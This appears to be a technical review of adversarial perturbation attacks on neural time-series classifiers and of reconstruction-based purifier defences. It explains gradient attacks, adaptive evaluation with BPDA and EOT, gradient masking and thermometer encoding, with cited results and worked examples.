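# Encoding and reconstruction defences against adversarial perturbations in neural time-series classifiers

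## How time-series classifiers are attacked, and what reconstruction is meant to do

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the voltage across a patient's chest, the current in a power line, or the samples of a radio signal or a voice. A time-series classifier assigns one label to the whole sequence. Neural networks do this accurately, but an attacker can make them give the wrong label with an adversarial perturbation, a very small change to the input computed for that purpose.

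One family of defences places a second model, a purifier, in front of the classifier. The purifier converts the incoming series into a restricted code and builds a new series from it, and the classifier receives only the new series. This process is meant to remove the perturbation while preserving the signal. Success depends on what the code keeps and whether the attacker knew about the purifier.

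### Classifying series, and the UCR archive

Ismail Fawaz (2020), in *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification*, explains time-series classification using electrocardiograms. A model trains on labelled recordings from healthy patients and patients with heart disease, then predicts whether a new recording shows a pathology. Another classifier, at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, helps operators align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, describe the classifier's input as the signals of two beam-loss monitors, recorded while the crystal turns. It classifies each stretch of signal as correct alignment, a misleading partial effect, or neither.

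Much of the research on attacks uses public test data from the UCR (University of California, Riverside) archive. Eamonn Keogh's group released it in 2002 with 16 datasets. It grew to 85 datasets in 2015 and 128 in 2018, according to *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026), which also enlarges a companion archive of multichannel series from 30 problems to 133. Each UCR dataset is one small classification problem. GunPoint, perhaps the best known, tracks the position of a person's hand, and the task is to tell whether the hand holds a gun.

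Some features of the archive affect how robustness figures should be read. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) explain in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that every dataset has one fixed split into training and test series, so that others can reproduce a result exactly. The test sets vary widely in size. StarLightCurves has 8,236 test series, while Beef has 30, so one changed label in Beef moves the accuracy by more than three percentage points. The older datasets are also z-normalised, meaning that each series has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 may therefore move each measurement by up to a tenth of the series' standard deviation. If every point moves by the full amount, the perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power, which is 20 decibels lower.

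Dau and colleagues also showed how easily the choice of datasets can make a method look better than it is. They removed the first quarter of every series, an obviously poor idea, and compared the result with a standard nearest-neighbour baseline. The truncated version won on all 20 hand-picked datasets, but on only 19 of the full 85. Results for a defence tested on three or four datasets may be misleading for the same reason.

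### Computing a perturbation

Write x for a series of T measurements, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. An adversarial perturbation δ is a series of the same length that changes the predicted label while staying within a budget ε:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the size of δ. The infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the usual choice for time series and equals the largest change at any single point. The 2-norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make a large change at one point by keeping the changes at other points small.

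Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss L, a number that is high when the prediction is wrong. The same calculus works in reverse. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss, using the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives the effect of each measurement on it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for images, does this in one step:

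x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every point moves by exactly ε, up or down. For small changes, the loss rises by about the sum of δₜ · gₜ over all time points t, where δₜ is the change at point t and gₜ is the gradient there. If no change may exceed ε in size, the attacker maximises this sum by setting each δₜ to +ε or −ε to match the sign of gₜ. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A longer series has more terms in that sum, so many individually negligible changes can add up to a large effect.

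This reasoning treats the loss as a straight slope, which it is only nearby. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₖ), y)))

Clip(v) = min(max(v, x − ε), x + ε)

The clipping keeps each point within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same steps but starts at a random place within the budget, x₀ = x + u, with each uₜ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. This is the version in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (Kroll, 2025). The random start helps the attacker avoid regions where the gradient is uninformative, especially if the attack runs several times. For other norms, a projection onto the corresponding ball replaces the clipping.

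Other common attacks include DeepFool, which approximates the classifier by a linear one around the current input, steps just over the nearest estimated class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a penalty that disappears once the classifier errs, rather than working within a fixed budget. AutoAttack runs four attacks with preset parameters, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Attackers can also train a network to produce perturbations. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) does this for time series, with a generator that needs one forward pass per series and no gradient of the classifier during the attack.

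### How vulnerable the classifiers are

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues gave the first broad demonstration in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019). They trained a residual network, then one of the most accurate architectures for the task, on the 85 UCR datasets of the time and attacked it with ε = 0.1. FGSM reduced its accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. On the Ham dataset, where the classifier distinguishes Spanish from French dry-cured ham by its spectrum, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. In another example, where an attacker would have an obvious financial motive, a small change to a spectrum made the network label cheap Robusta coffee as the more expensive Arabica.

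Short series were harder to attack, as expected from the sum of gradients. ItalyPowerDemand, with only 24 points per series, was the second hardest dataset in the archive for both attacks.

Later classifiers are also vulnerable. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, tested InceptionTime, a stronger convolutional architecture, on the 2018 archive. Its accuracy fell from 0.823 on clean data to 0.437 under PGD with changes of at most 0.1. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates between 69% and 92% for seven attacks on three classifiers and three UCR datasets, at a larger budget of 0.25. An attack counts as successful in that paper if the classifier gives any label other than the true one, so the rates may include series that were already misclassified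 before the attack.

Kroll's results are milder. He attacked three self-supervised models, which learn features from unlabelled series before a conventional classifier is added, across all 128 datasets at ε = 0.1. PGD lowered accuracy, relative to its clean value, by about 7% for TS2Vec, 20% for TS-TCC and 28% for Series2Vec. Self-supervision may protect TS2Vec, but two results cast doubt on TS-TCC's robustness. The many-step BIM did less damage to it (8.6%) than the one-step FGSM (12.0%), although a well-functioning many-step attack should do more. Perturbations computed on other networks also harmed TS-TCC about as much as those computed on the model itself. Kroll suspects gradient masking, in which the model's gradients misdirect the attack and make the model appear more robust than it is.

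Baronov and colleagues' figures contain the same kind of anomaly. At budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, iterative FGSM changed 98.9% of one convolutional network's predictions on GunPoint, while the single-step version changed 6.4%. For a recurrent network on PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use, the single-step attack changed more predictions than the iterative one, 36.1% against 11.3%. If they had run only one attack, one of these two networks would have looked safe. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack, depends on the attack used and is higher when the attack is weak.

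### Why a change shows more in a plotted series

Image attacks are well known largely because people cannot see them, but perturbations to time series are easier to notice. Gu and colleagues compare altering one point of a series to altering a whole line of pixels in an image. An image perturbation is spread over tens of thousands of pixels, and people overlook the slight change in each pixel's shade. A plot of a series shows each value as a height, so a displaced point appears as a kink in a smooth curve. FGSM perturbations are also recognisable by their shape. Because FGSM moves each point by exactly +ε or −ε, the perturbation looks like a square wave, with stretches of the signal raised or lowered by the same amount.

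Gu and colleagues make their attack harder to notice by concentrating the change on the short segment that best separates the classes and filtering out the perturbation's slow components, which leaves a fast ripple. The attack matches the success of others with a perturbation about 17% smaller in the 2-norm. But a smoothing purifier should remove a fast ripple most easily, while the slow shifts that a person would spot in a plot are more likely to survive.

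In many systems nobody looks at a plot of the signal, so the limit on perturbation size needs a justification other than being invisible to a human viewer. The CERN team chose bounds that match the monitors' noise in normal operation.

### Encoding and reconstruction

The basic purifier is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder E maps the series x to a code z = E(x), and the decoder D maps the code back to a series x̂ = D(z). Training minimises a reconstruction loss, most simply the mean squared error between input and output:

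average over the training data of ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Without any restriction, the encoder and decoder could learn to copy their input, including the perturbation. The bottleneck prevents this by limiting the representation passed between them, perhaps to 10 numbers for a series of 150, or to a choice from a fixed list of codes. Because this representation cannot hold everything, the networks learn to keep the information that most reduces the error on typical series. Designers often add noise to the training inputs and train the model to reconstruct the clean series, so that it learns to discard disturbances. Diffusion models, another kind of purifier, remove noise in many small steps.

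Reconstruction defences rest on a geometric argument. A series of 150 measurements is a point in a 150-dimensional space. Heartbeats or hand movements vary in only a few ways, such as speed, height and timing, so their series lie near a set of much lower dimension. The classifier was trained only on points near this set, so training did not constrain its behaviour elsewhere. Its gradient may therefore point largely away from the set, in directions where the label changes quickly but real signals do not vary. If reconstruction returns the input to the nearest point of the set, it would then remove most of the perturbation.

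A flat set makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose that clean series of 150 points lie exactly in a ten-dimensional linear subspace, and let P be the orthogonal projection onto it, which plays the part of the purifier. A perturbed input becomes

P(x + δ) = x + Pδ

and only Pδ, the component of the perturbation inside the subspace, reaches the classifier. For a perturbation in a random direction, that component has on average 10/150 of the squared length, about 7%. Against random noise the defence is excellent.

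An attacker, however, can choose a perturbation δ inside the subspace, where Pδ = δ and the purifier leaves it unchanged. The gradient of the full pipeline f(P(x)) provides such a direction, because the chain rule puts a factor P in front of the classifier's gradient, and the result always lies in the subspace. Real purifiers are nonlinear and imperfect, but they have a similar weakness, since a code that can represent the difference between two classes can also represent a step from one towards the other. The defence then helps only to the extent that the steps needed to change the predicted class are larger than the attacker's budget.

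A purifier can also fail in the opposite way, by removing useful detail. Mean squared error gives most weight to large-amplitude features, but the feature that separates two classes may be a small notch or a brief burst. A purifier can reproduce the overall shape faithfully and still erase that feature, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. How much detail a classifier can lose varies widely. Dau and colleagues found that simple smoothing cut a nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the CBF dataset from 0.148 to 0.055, whereas dropping the first quarter of each series in MedicalImages lowered accuracy by 23 points. The CBF result is also a reason to compare any purifier with a plain smoothing filter, since part of the purifier's benefit may come from smoothing alone.

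A tighter bottleneck leaves the attacker fewer directions and the classifier less evidence, so guarding against one failure tends to invite the other.

### What the attacker knows

Attacks are usually named for how much access the attacker has to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has its architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. In a common one, the attacker trains a substitute model, computes perturbations against it, and applies them to the real target, where they often still work. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues perturbed series against their residual network and gave them to a different convolutional network, whose accuracy fell by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

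When a purifier protects the classifier, attacks differ in whether they take it into account. A defence-unaware attack is computed against the classifier alone and then passed through the purifier. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and targets the whole pipeline. This attacker needs backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) if the purifier has steps without a usable gradient, and expectation over transformation (EOT) if it makes random choices.

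Papers on purifiers use "white-box" both for attackers who know everything about the classifier but nothing about the purifier and for attackers who know the full pipeline. The two tests can give very different results for the same defence, so a reader can learn little from the label alone. A reader can tell which test was run by checking whether the attack computed gradients through the classifier alone or through the purifier as well.

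The CERN study shows the effect with ordinary preprocessing. Before the network receives a window of signal, the system z-normalises it and pads it with zeros to a fixed length of 630. Fink and colleagues included these steps in the function they attacked, and with one attack library found that 83.8% of test windows kept their label. They then let the attack ignore the padding, so part of each perturbation fell on positions that the real system resets to zero. When these perturbations were tested on the real system, 91.9% of windows kept their label. The classifier was the same in both tests, and the attack had overlooked only the padding, a far simpler step than a purifier.

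### Adversarial training, the usual comparison

The standard alternative to purification changes the classifier itself. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that do well on the worst perturbation within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. Each training step runs PGD against the current network and adds the perturbed series to the training data with their correct labels. Han trained InceptionTime this way on the UCR archive, and Fink and colleagues used it to fine-tune the CERN network after normal training.

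| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Han: clean accuracy | 0.823 | 0.807 |
| Han: FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 0.486 | 0.579 |
| Han: PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.437 | 0.538 |
| Fink and colleagues: clean accuracy | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| Fink and colleagues: PGD, half budget | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Fink and colleagues: PGD, full budget | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| Fink and colleagues: PGD, double budget | 0.392 | 0.578 |

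The CERN results under attack give the share of windows whose label did not change. The full CERN budget allows a shift of 0.10 standard deviations common to both monitors, plus 0.02 for each monitor separately, so it is close to Han's in size but more constrained in form.

Adversarial training gives moderate gains. On the UCR archive, it recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to PGD, but took 22 times as long as ordinary training. Han also notes that it often gives limited resistance to kinds of attack not used in training. A purifier could avoid much of this extra computation, because it can be placed in front of a classifier already in service without changing the classifier's weights, and it can learn to reconstruct without labels. A fair comparison requires the same attack budget for both defences. It also requires attacks that target the purifier and classifier together, because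 PGD against an adversarially trained network already differentiates through the entire defence.

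## How a defence is tested by an attacker who knows it

An attack designed without knowledge of the purifier shows only whether the purifier removes one particular perturbation. An attacker who knew about the purifier would look for one it doesn't remove.

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply this principle to neural-network defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They regard resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to attackers who know about it.

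An attacker who knows the defence can still fail to break it if the attack is badly designed. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. They broke every one with better attacks built from well-known techniques.

### The gradient of the whole pipeline

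Let g be the purifier and f the classifier, so that the pipeline is f(g(x)). The attacker wants to raise the loss L(f(g(x)), y), and the chain rule gives its gradient:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x)

The factor on the right is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the purified series g(x), which is the classifier's input. J(x) is the purifier's Jacobian, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output point i changes with input point j. Multiplying by the transpose Jᵀ converts the gradient with respect to g(x) into the gradient with respect to the original input x. The unaware attack leaves out J and evaluates the classifier's gradient at x instead of g(x).

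### An example with four points

Suppose that a series has four points and that the classifier computes the score w·x, with w = (3, −1, −1, 3). A positive score gives the correct label. The purifier replaces points 1 and 2 by their mean, and points 3 and 4 by theirs. The clean series is x = (0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), with the score

3(0.1) − 0.1 − 0.05 + 3(0.05) = 0.3

The two points in each pair are already equal, so the purifier leaves x unchanged and the defended score is also 0.3. The attacker may move each point by up to 0.1.

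An unaware attacker moves each point against the sign of its weight:

δ = (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.1)

Without the purifier, the score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 0.8, to −0.5, and the label is wrong. But in each pair one point rises by as much as the other falls, so the perturbed series, (0, 0.2, 0.15, −0.05), still has the pair means 0.1 and 0.05. The purifier therefore restores the clean series, and the defended score stays at 0.3. If testing stopped here, the defence would appear completely successful.

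The adaptive attacker includes the purifier's Jacobian. Because the purifier is linear, J is the same for every input:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Output 4 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Multiplying gives Jᵀw = (1, 1, 1, 1), since the mean of 3 and −1 is 1 in both pairs. The defended score is therefore just the sum of the four points, and the best attack lowers them all:

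δ = (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1)

The defended score falls by 0.4, to −0.1, and the label flips. The purifier cannot remove this perturbation, because both points in each pair move together.

The purifier still gives some protection, because it doubles the budget the attacker needs. The classifier alone fails at budgets above 0.3/8 = 0.0375, and the pipeline fails at budgets above 0.3/4 = 0.075. From the test with an unaware attacker, one would conclude that no budget is enough.

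### Exact gradients

If a purifier consists of smooth operations, as an averaging filter or an ordinary autoencoder does, the attacker can compute the exact gradient automatically with the software used to train neural networks. The attacker then runs PGD on the pipeline as if it were one network.

Calculating the gradient through a long purifier takes a lot of memory. A diffusion purifier may run its network a hundred times in succession, and ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate values of every run. The first tests of DiffPure, a diffusion purifier for images, approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing the steps. *ADBM* (2024) reports that later researchers found this attack flawed. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) saves memory by computing the exact gradient of a surrogate,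 a slightly different purifier that takes denoising steps five times as large.

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the defence itself. It stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others when needed, which uses less memory but takes longer. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses it for the whole pipeline, and *DiffAttack* (2023) similarly saves memory by processing the purifier in segments.

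Code may compute a gradient incorrectly even when the method is exact in principle. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, researchers have found diffusion pipelines that returned incorrect gradients. An attacker can catch such errors by holding the purifier's random noise fixed, changing one input point slightly, and comparing the resulting change in the loss with the computed gradient.

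### BPDA: replacing a missing gradient

Some purifiers have no useful gradient. A codebook purifier, for example, replaces each stretch of signal with the nearest entry in a fixed list. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the chosen entry the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails, although a slightly larger change might select a different entry and alter the label.

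Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced, gets round this with a differentiable substitute h that resembles g. Each step of the attack has three parts:

1. Run the real purifier to get u = g(x).
2. Compute the classifier's gradient at the purified series, v = ∇ᵤL(f(u), y).
3. Move x in the direction given by J_h(x)ᵀv, using the substitute's Jacobian in place of the purifier's.

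The simplest substitute is the identity, h(x) = x, which passes v back unchanged. This is reasonable because a purifier should return something close to its input, g(x) ≈ x. A closer substitute might be a smooth ramp in place of a step, as in the attack that defeated thermometer encoding on images, or a small network that the attacker trains on pairs of x and g(x). The attacker uses the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, their attacks became much weaker or failed completely. BPDA tends to need more steps than an attack that uses exact gradients, because the direction of each step is slightly wrong.

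In the four-point example, BPDA with the identity gives the gradient w, so it repeats the unaware attack and leaves the defended score at 0.3. More steps or new starting points would not help, because w is the same everywhere. A failed BPDA attack therefore does not prove that a defence is robust.

This happens even though the purifier returns the clean series exactly. BPDA needs the slopes of g and h to agree, and equal values do not guarantee this. Here the identity gives the direction (1, −1, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to the useful direction (1, 1, 1, 1). A linear substitute fitted to the purifier's outputs for four independent inputs would recover J and find the successful attack.

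Such exact cancellation is unusual. If the third weight were 1 instead of −1, an attack using the identity would still lower the defended score by 0.4, compared with 0.6 for one using the exact gradient.

### Where the identity works

A July 2026 comparison shows how much the choice of gradient matters. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two smoothing filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion purifiers on 500 images. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

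Both adaptive attacks in the table below ran each image through DDIM, a small diffusion purifier, while computing the perturbation. One replaced DDIM with the identity function in the backward pass, and the other used DDIM's own gradient. Wang and colleagues then applied the perturbations to all eight purifiers. The figures are average error rates.

| Attack | Filters and JPEG | Diffusion purifiers |
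|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 4.7% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 27.9% | 9.6% |
| BPDA with the identity | 71.2% | 33.4% |
| Gradient through DDIM | 90.9% | 72.6% |

The diffusion purifiers look almost invulnerable to the unaware attack, and the classifier still labels two-thirds of the images correctly under BPDA with the identity. With a better gradient and the same budget, the attack reduces that share to just over a quarter.

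Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how much each purifier changes its input. Filters and JPEG return nearly the image they receive, so the identity is a reasonable substitute for them, whereas diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images. Measurements by Liu and Wei (2025) in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* support this. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, diffusion purification increased the 2-norm distance between attacked images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64.

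The results for the two groups overlap. BPDA with the identity succeeded more often against the diffusion purifier SSNI (64.0%) than against JPEG (54.2%). In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed SSNI to add less noise to cleaner inputs, which may keep it closer to the identity.

The experiment also tests filters only indirectly. Every test replaced DDIM's gradient with the identity, so the filter results show that the perturbations survive filtering, but do not measure BPDA aimed at a filter. Athalye and colleagues had already defeated JPEG compression by attacking it directly with the identity.

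### EOT: averaging over randomness

Many purifiers make random choices, such as the noise a diffusion model adds. A gradient computed with one random draw suits that draw and may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over n draws r₁ to rₙ:

∇ₓ E[L(f(gᵣ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(f(gᵣᵢ(x)), y)

The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

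The averaging has to happen at every step of the attack. One of the thirteen defences mixes each image with others at random, and its original test instead averaged the finished perturbations from separate attacks. Accuracy was about 57%, close to the 63.4% under an attack that did not account for the defence. Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the full mixing step each time and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence. Restarting the attack with new noise does not replace averaging either. Against ME-Net, which deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image, averaging 40 draws per step lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%.

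Computing resources often limit how many draws a test uses. Wang and colleagues found that their attack succeeded against DiffPure on 49.0% of images with one draw, 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten, so the success rate was still rising at ten draws. Going from five to ten raised the time per image from 2.3 to 21.4 minutes, because ten draws did not fit in memory together.

EOT may remain limited even with more draws, because it finds a perturbation that works well on average, while each test uses a single new draw. Liu and Wei therefore describe it as a transfer attack, computed on one system and used on another. When they used the same fixed noise for attack and test, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD fell to 23.7%. With fresh noise, it was 71.9% under plain PGD and 59.3% with EOT. They attribute the difference to gradient masking caused by randomness.

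That difference counts as real protection only if the attacker cannot predict the noise. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to draw fresh randomness in secret, provided that the attacker knows its distribution. An attacker under those rules cannot use the fixed-noise attack, so 23.7% understates the accuracy on a single attempt. The protection disappears if the system reuses a known random seed, and it weakens if the attacker can submit the same series repeatedly until the defence fails on one draw. Reporting both figures lets readers judge which applies.

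### Attacks that use no gradients

An attacker can also estimate the gradient by querying the pipeline, most simply by changing one point at a time and recording the change in the score. In the four-point example, this takes five queries, one for the clean series and one for each changed point, and gives the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) that BPDA missed.

This takes T + 1 queries per step for a series of T points. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) changes all points at once. It draws a vector v of random +1s and −1s, and estimates the gradient from two queries a small distance h to either side:

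[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h · v

Averaging over many such vectors improves the estimate. If the system reveals only labels, the Boundary Attack can start from a misclassified input and move along the class boundary towards the clean input. Such attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per input.

A gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient-based one, so if it succeeds where the gradient-based attack fails, that is strong evidence that the gradients were at fault. The opposite result is much weaker evidence that the gradients are sound. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on several image classifiers and, for all but one model, treats SPSA's weaker performance as confirmation that there is no gradient masking. But for most models, the SPSA gradient estimates averaged only 16 samples, on images of 784 pixels. An attack this rough could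 do worse than PGD even when PGD performs poorly. The check is even less reliable for randomised purifiers, because their noise can hide the small differences in loss that SPSA measures.

### Signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. The gradients may be missing or wrong, as with a codebook, they may be random, or they may vanish or explode as they pass back through a long chain of operations. Seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference depended on one of these effects.

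The first five signs in the table are theirs, and the sixth comes from Tramèr and colleagues. In each case a stronger attack does no better than a weaker one.

| Warning sign | Four-point example under BPDA with the identity |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative attacks | No: both find the same perturbation |
| Gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based attacks | Yes: five queries are enough to find the flip |
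| Random sampling finds errors that the attack misses | Yes: about 1 in 384 uniform random perturbations flips the label |
| A much larger budget brings no more success | Yes: the defended score stays at 0.3 |
| Some inputs survive an unlimited budget | Yes, for the same reason |
| The adaptive attack does no better than the unaware one | Yes: the two are identical |

The example passes the first check and fails the other five, so a single check is unreliable. The first sign does occur in time-series work. Kroll found it in TS-TCC, and Baronov and colleagues' results show it for a recurrent network on household electricity data. A defence with none of these signs may still have masked gradients, and *Auto-ART* finds no single procedure that detects masking in every kind of system.

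### What a sound test should report

Carlini and colleagues offer a long checklist and warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item. The minimum checks for a purifier are as follows.

- Gradients through the purifier. The report should state whether they are exact or come from a substitute, and which substitute. An unaware attack is useful only as a baseline.
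- Enough steps. Doubling their number should no longer lower accuracy. For one image defence that combined several networks, Tramèr and colleagues cut accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size, then to 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three repeats. A different kind of attack took it to zero.
- Enough random draws. Accuracy should level off as the number per step grows. The attack should also succeed when the noise is fixed; if it does not, randomness is not the only obstacle.
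- A gradient-free check. The comparison should be made input by input, because an average can hide cases that only the gradient-free attack solves.
- Accuracy at increasing budgets, until it reaches zero. With no limit, an attacker can replace the series with one from another class, so any remaining accuracy points to a fault in the attack.

The last check exposed a problem with a speech-recognition defence that compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. The original attack failed on some recordings even with unlimited distortion. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a simpler attack that always succeeded. It needed a median change of 46 units on a 16-bit scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence.

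A test that uses several attacks should count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it, as AutoAttack does. If two attacks each fool a pipeline on 30 of 100 correctly classified series, each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%. But if the two sets of 30 do not overlap, the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

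## Sensor data: thermometer codes and a jointly trained encoder and decoder

Many Internet of Things (IoT) devices, such as smart meters and factory sensors, use neural networks to classify their readings. In *An IoT time series data security model for adversarial attack*, Yang, Abbasi and colleagues (2021) tried to protect such a network by reconstructing its input. They warn that changing even one point in a series could lead to a wrong decision.

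The defence first uses thermometer encoding, a fixed rule that turns each measurement into a row of bits. A jointly trained encoder and decoder then rebuild the original series from the bits, and a residual network (ResNet) classifies the result. The ResNet also trains on rebuilt series, so it can adapt to any distortion from the reconstruction. This means these steps can't simply be added in front of a classifier already in use.

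Yang and colleagues report that the trained model resists FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, "to some extent". The significance of this result depends largely on the thermometer code, which other researchers had proposed and broken on images three years earlier.

### How the code works

Thermometer encoding compares a value x between 0 and 1 with a series of thresholds. With l levels, bit k of the code is

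τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l

With ten levels, the thresholds are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The value 0.37 exceeds the first three, so its code is 1110000000. The run of ones grows longer as the value rises, like the column in a thermometer. No value exceeds 1, so the tenth bit is always zero, and the other nine thresholds give ten possible codes.

| Change to 0.37 | New value | Code |
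|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 1110000000 |
| +0.02 | 0.39 | 1110000000 |
| −0.02 | 0.35 | 1110000000 |
| +0.04 | 0.41 | 1111000000 |
| +0.10 | 0.47 | 1111000000 |
| −0.10 | 0.27 | 1100000000 |

A change of 0.02 has no effect here, and a change of 0.1, the full width of a level, always moves a value by exactly one level if the value stays within the range. Between those sizes, the effect depends on the starting value. Raising 0.72 by 0.03 gives 0.75, which has the same code, but lowering it by 0.03 gives 0.69, which has a different one. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) uses 0.72 and 0.75 as its example and says that changes smaller than a level have no effect, which is true only for some starting values.

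The thermometer code also preserves order, because neighbouring levels differ in one bit and levels further apart differ in more. In a one-hot code, the more common way to represent categories, only the bit for the value's own level is set, so any two levels differ in two bits however far apart they are.

### Budgets smaller than a level

Suppose the values of a series are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker may move each by up to 0.02. With ten levels, 36% of the values lie within 0.02 of a threshold between levels, and the attacker can change only those values' codes. At a limit of 0.05, half the width of a level, every value outside the lowest and highest levels is within reach of a threshold. At 0.1, the attacker can move any such value either up or down a level.

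This suggests using fewer levels. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) makes that argument for agents that learn by trial and error. The method rounds each input number to one of K learned values. A smaller K leaves the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from, but reduces normal performance somewhat. In a thermometer code with ten levels, a budget of 0.02 puts about 54 of 150 evenly spread points within reach of a threshold. Each of those points has two possible codes, so the attacker can produce 2⁵⁴ different encoded series, or about 18 million billion. With five levels, only 24 points are within reach, and the number of possible series falls to about 17 million.

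However, the number of choices does not reliably predict the damage. If the attacker raises every point by 0.02, 18% of the points in the ten-level code cross a threshold, and each of them jumps by 0.1. The average rise is 0.018, almost as much as the attacker added. With five levels, 8% of the points cross and each jumps by 0.2, for an average rise of 0.016. Rounding blocks the change at most points and magnifies it at the rest. The code would therefore give little protection to a classifier that responds roughly in proportion to its inputs.

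Real signals are less evenly spread, which can make their codes easier or harder to attack. If a sensor rests at 0.35 for most of a recording, a perturbation of at most 0.02 can't change its code during that time, but if it rests at 0.40, it sits on a threshold and a tiny perturbation is enough. Measurement noise would also flip that bit back and forth, so a clean recording could look less steady after encoding than it was.

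### Fitting a series into the range

Pixel values have fixed limits, so an image is easy to scale to values between 0 and 1. A series of measurements often has no such limits, and the choice of scale determines how much a given perturbation budget allows an attacker to change the series.

A series from the UCR archive might have a standard deviation of one and values from −2.5 to 2.5. Rescaling divides everything by five, so the usual budget of 0.1 standard deviations becomes 0.02. With a ten-level code, many points are too far from a threshold for the attacker to push them across it. With 25 levels, each level is 0.04 wide, and the same budget can push nearly every point across a threshold. Adding levels to preserve detail therefore lets the attacker change the codes of more points.

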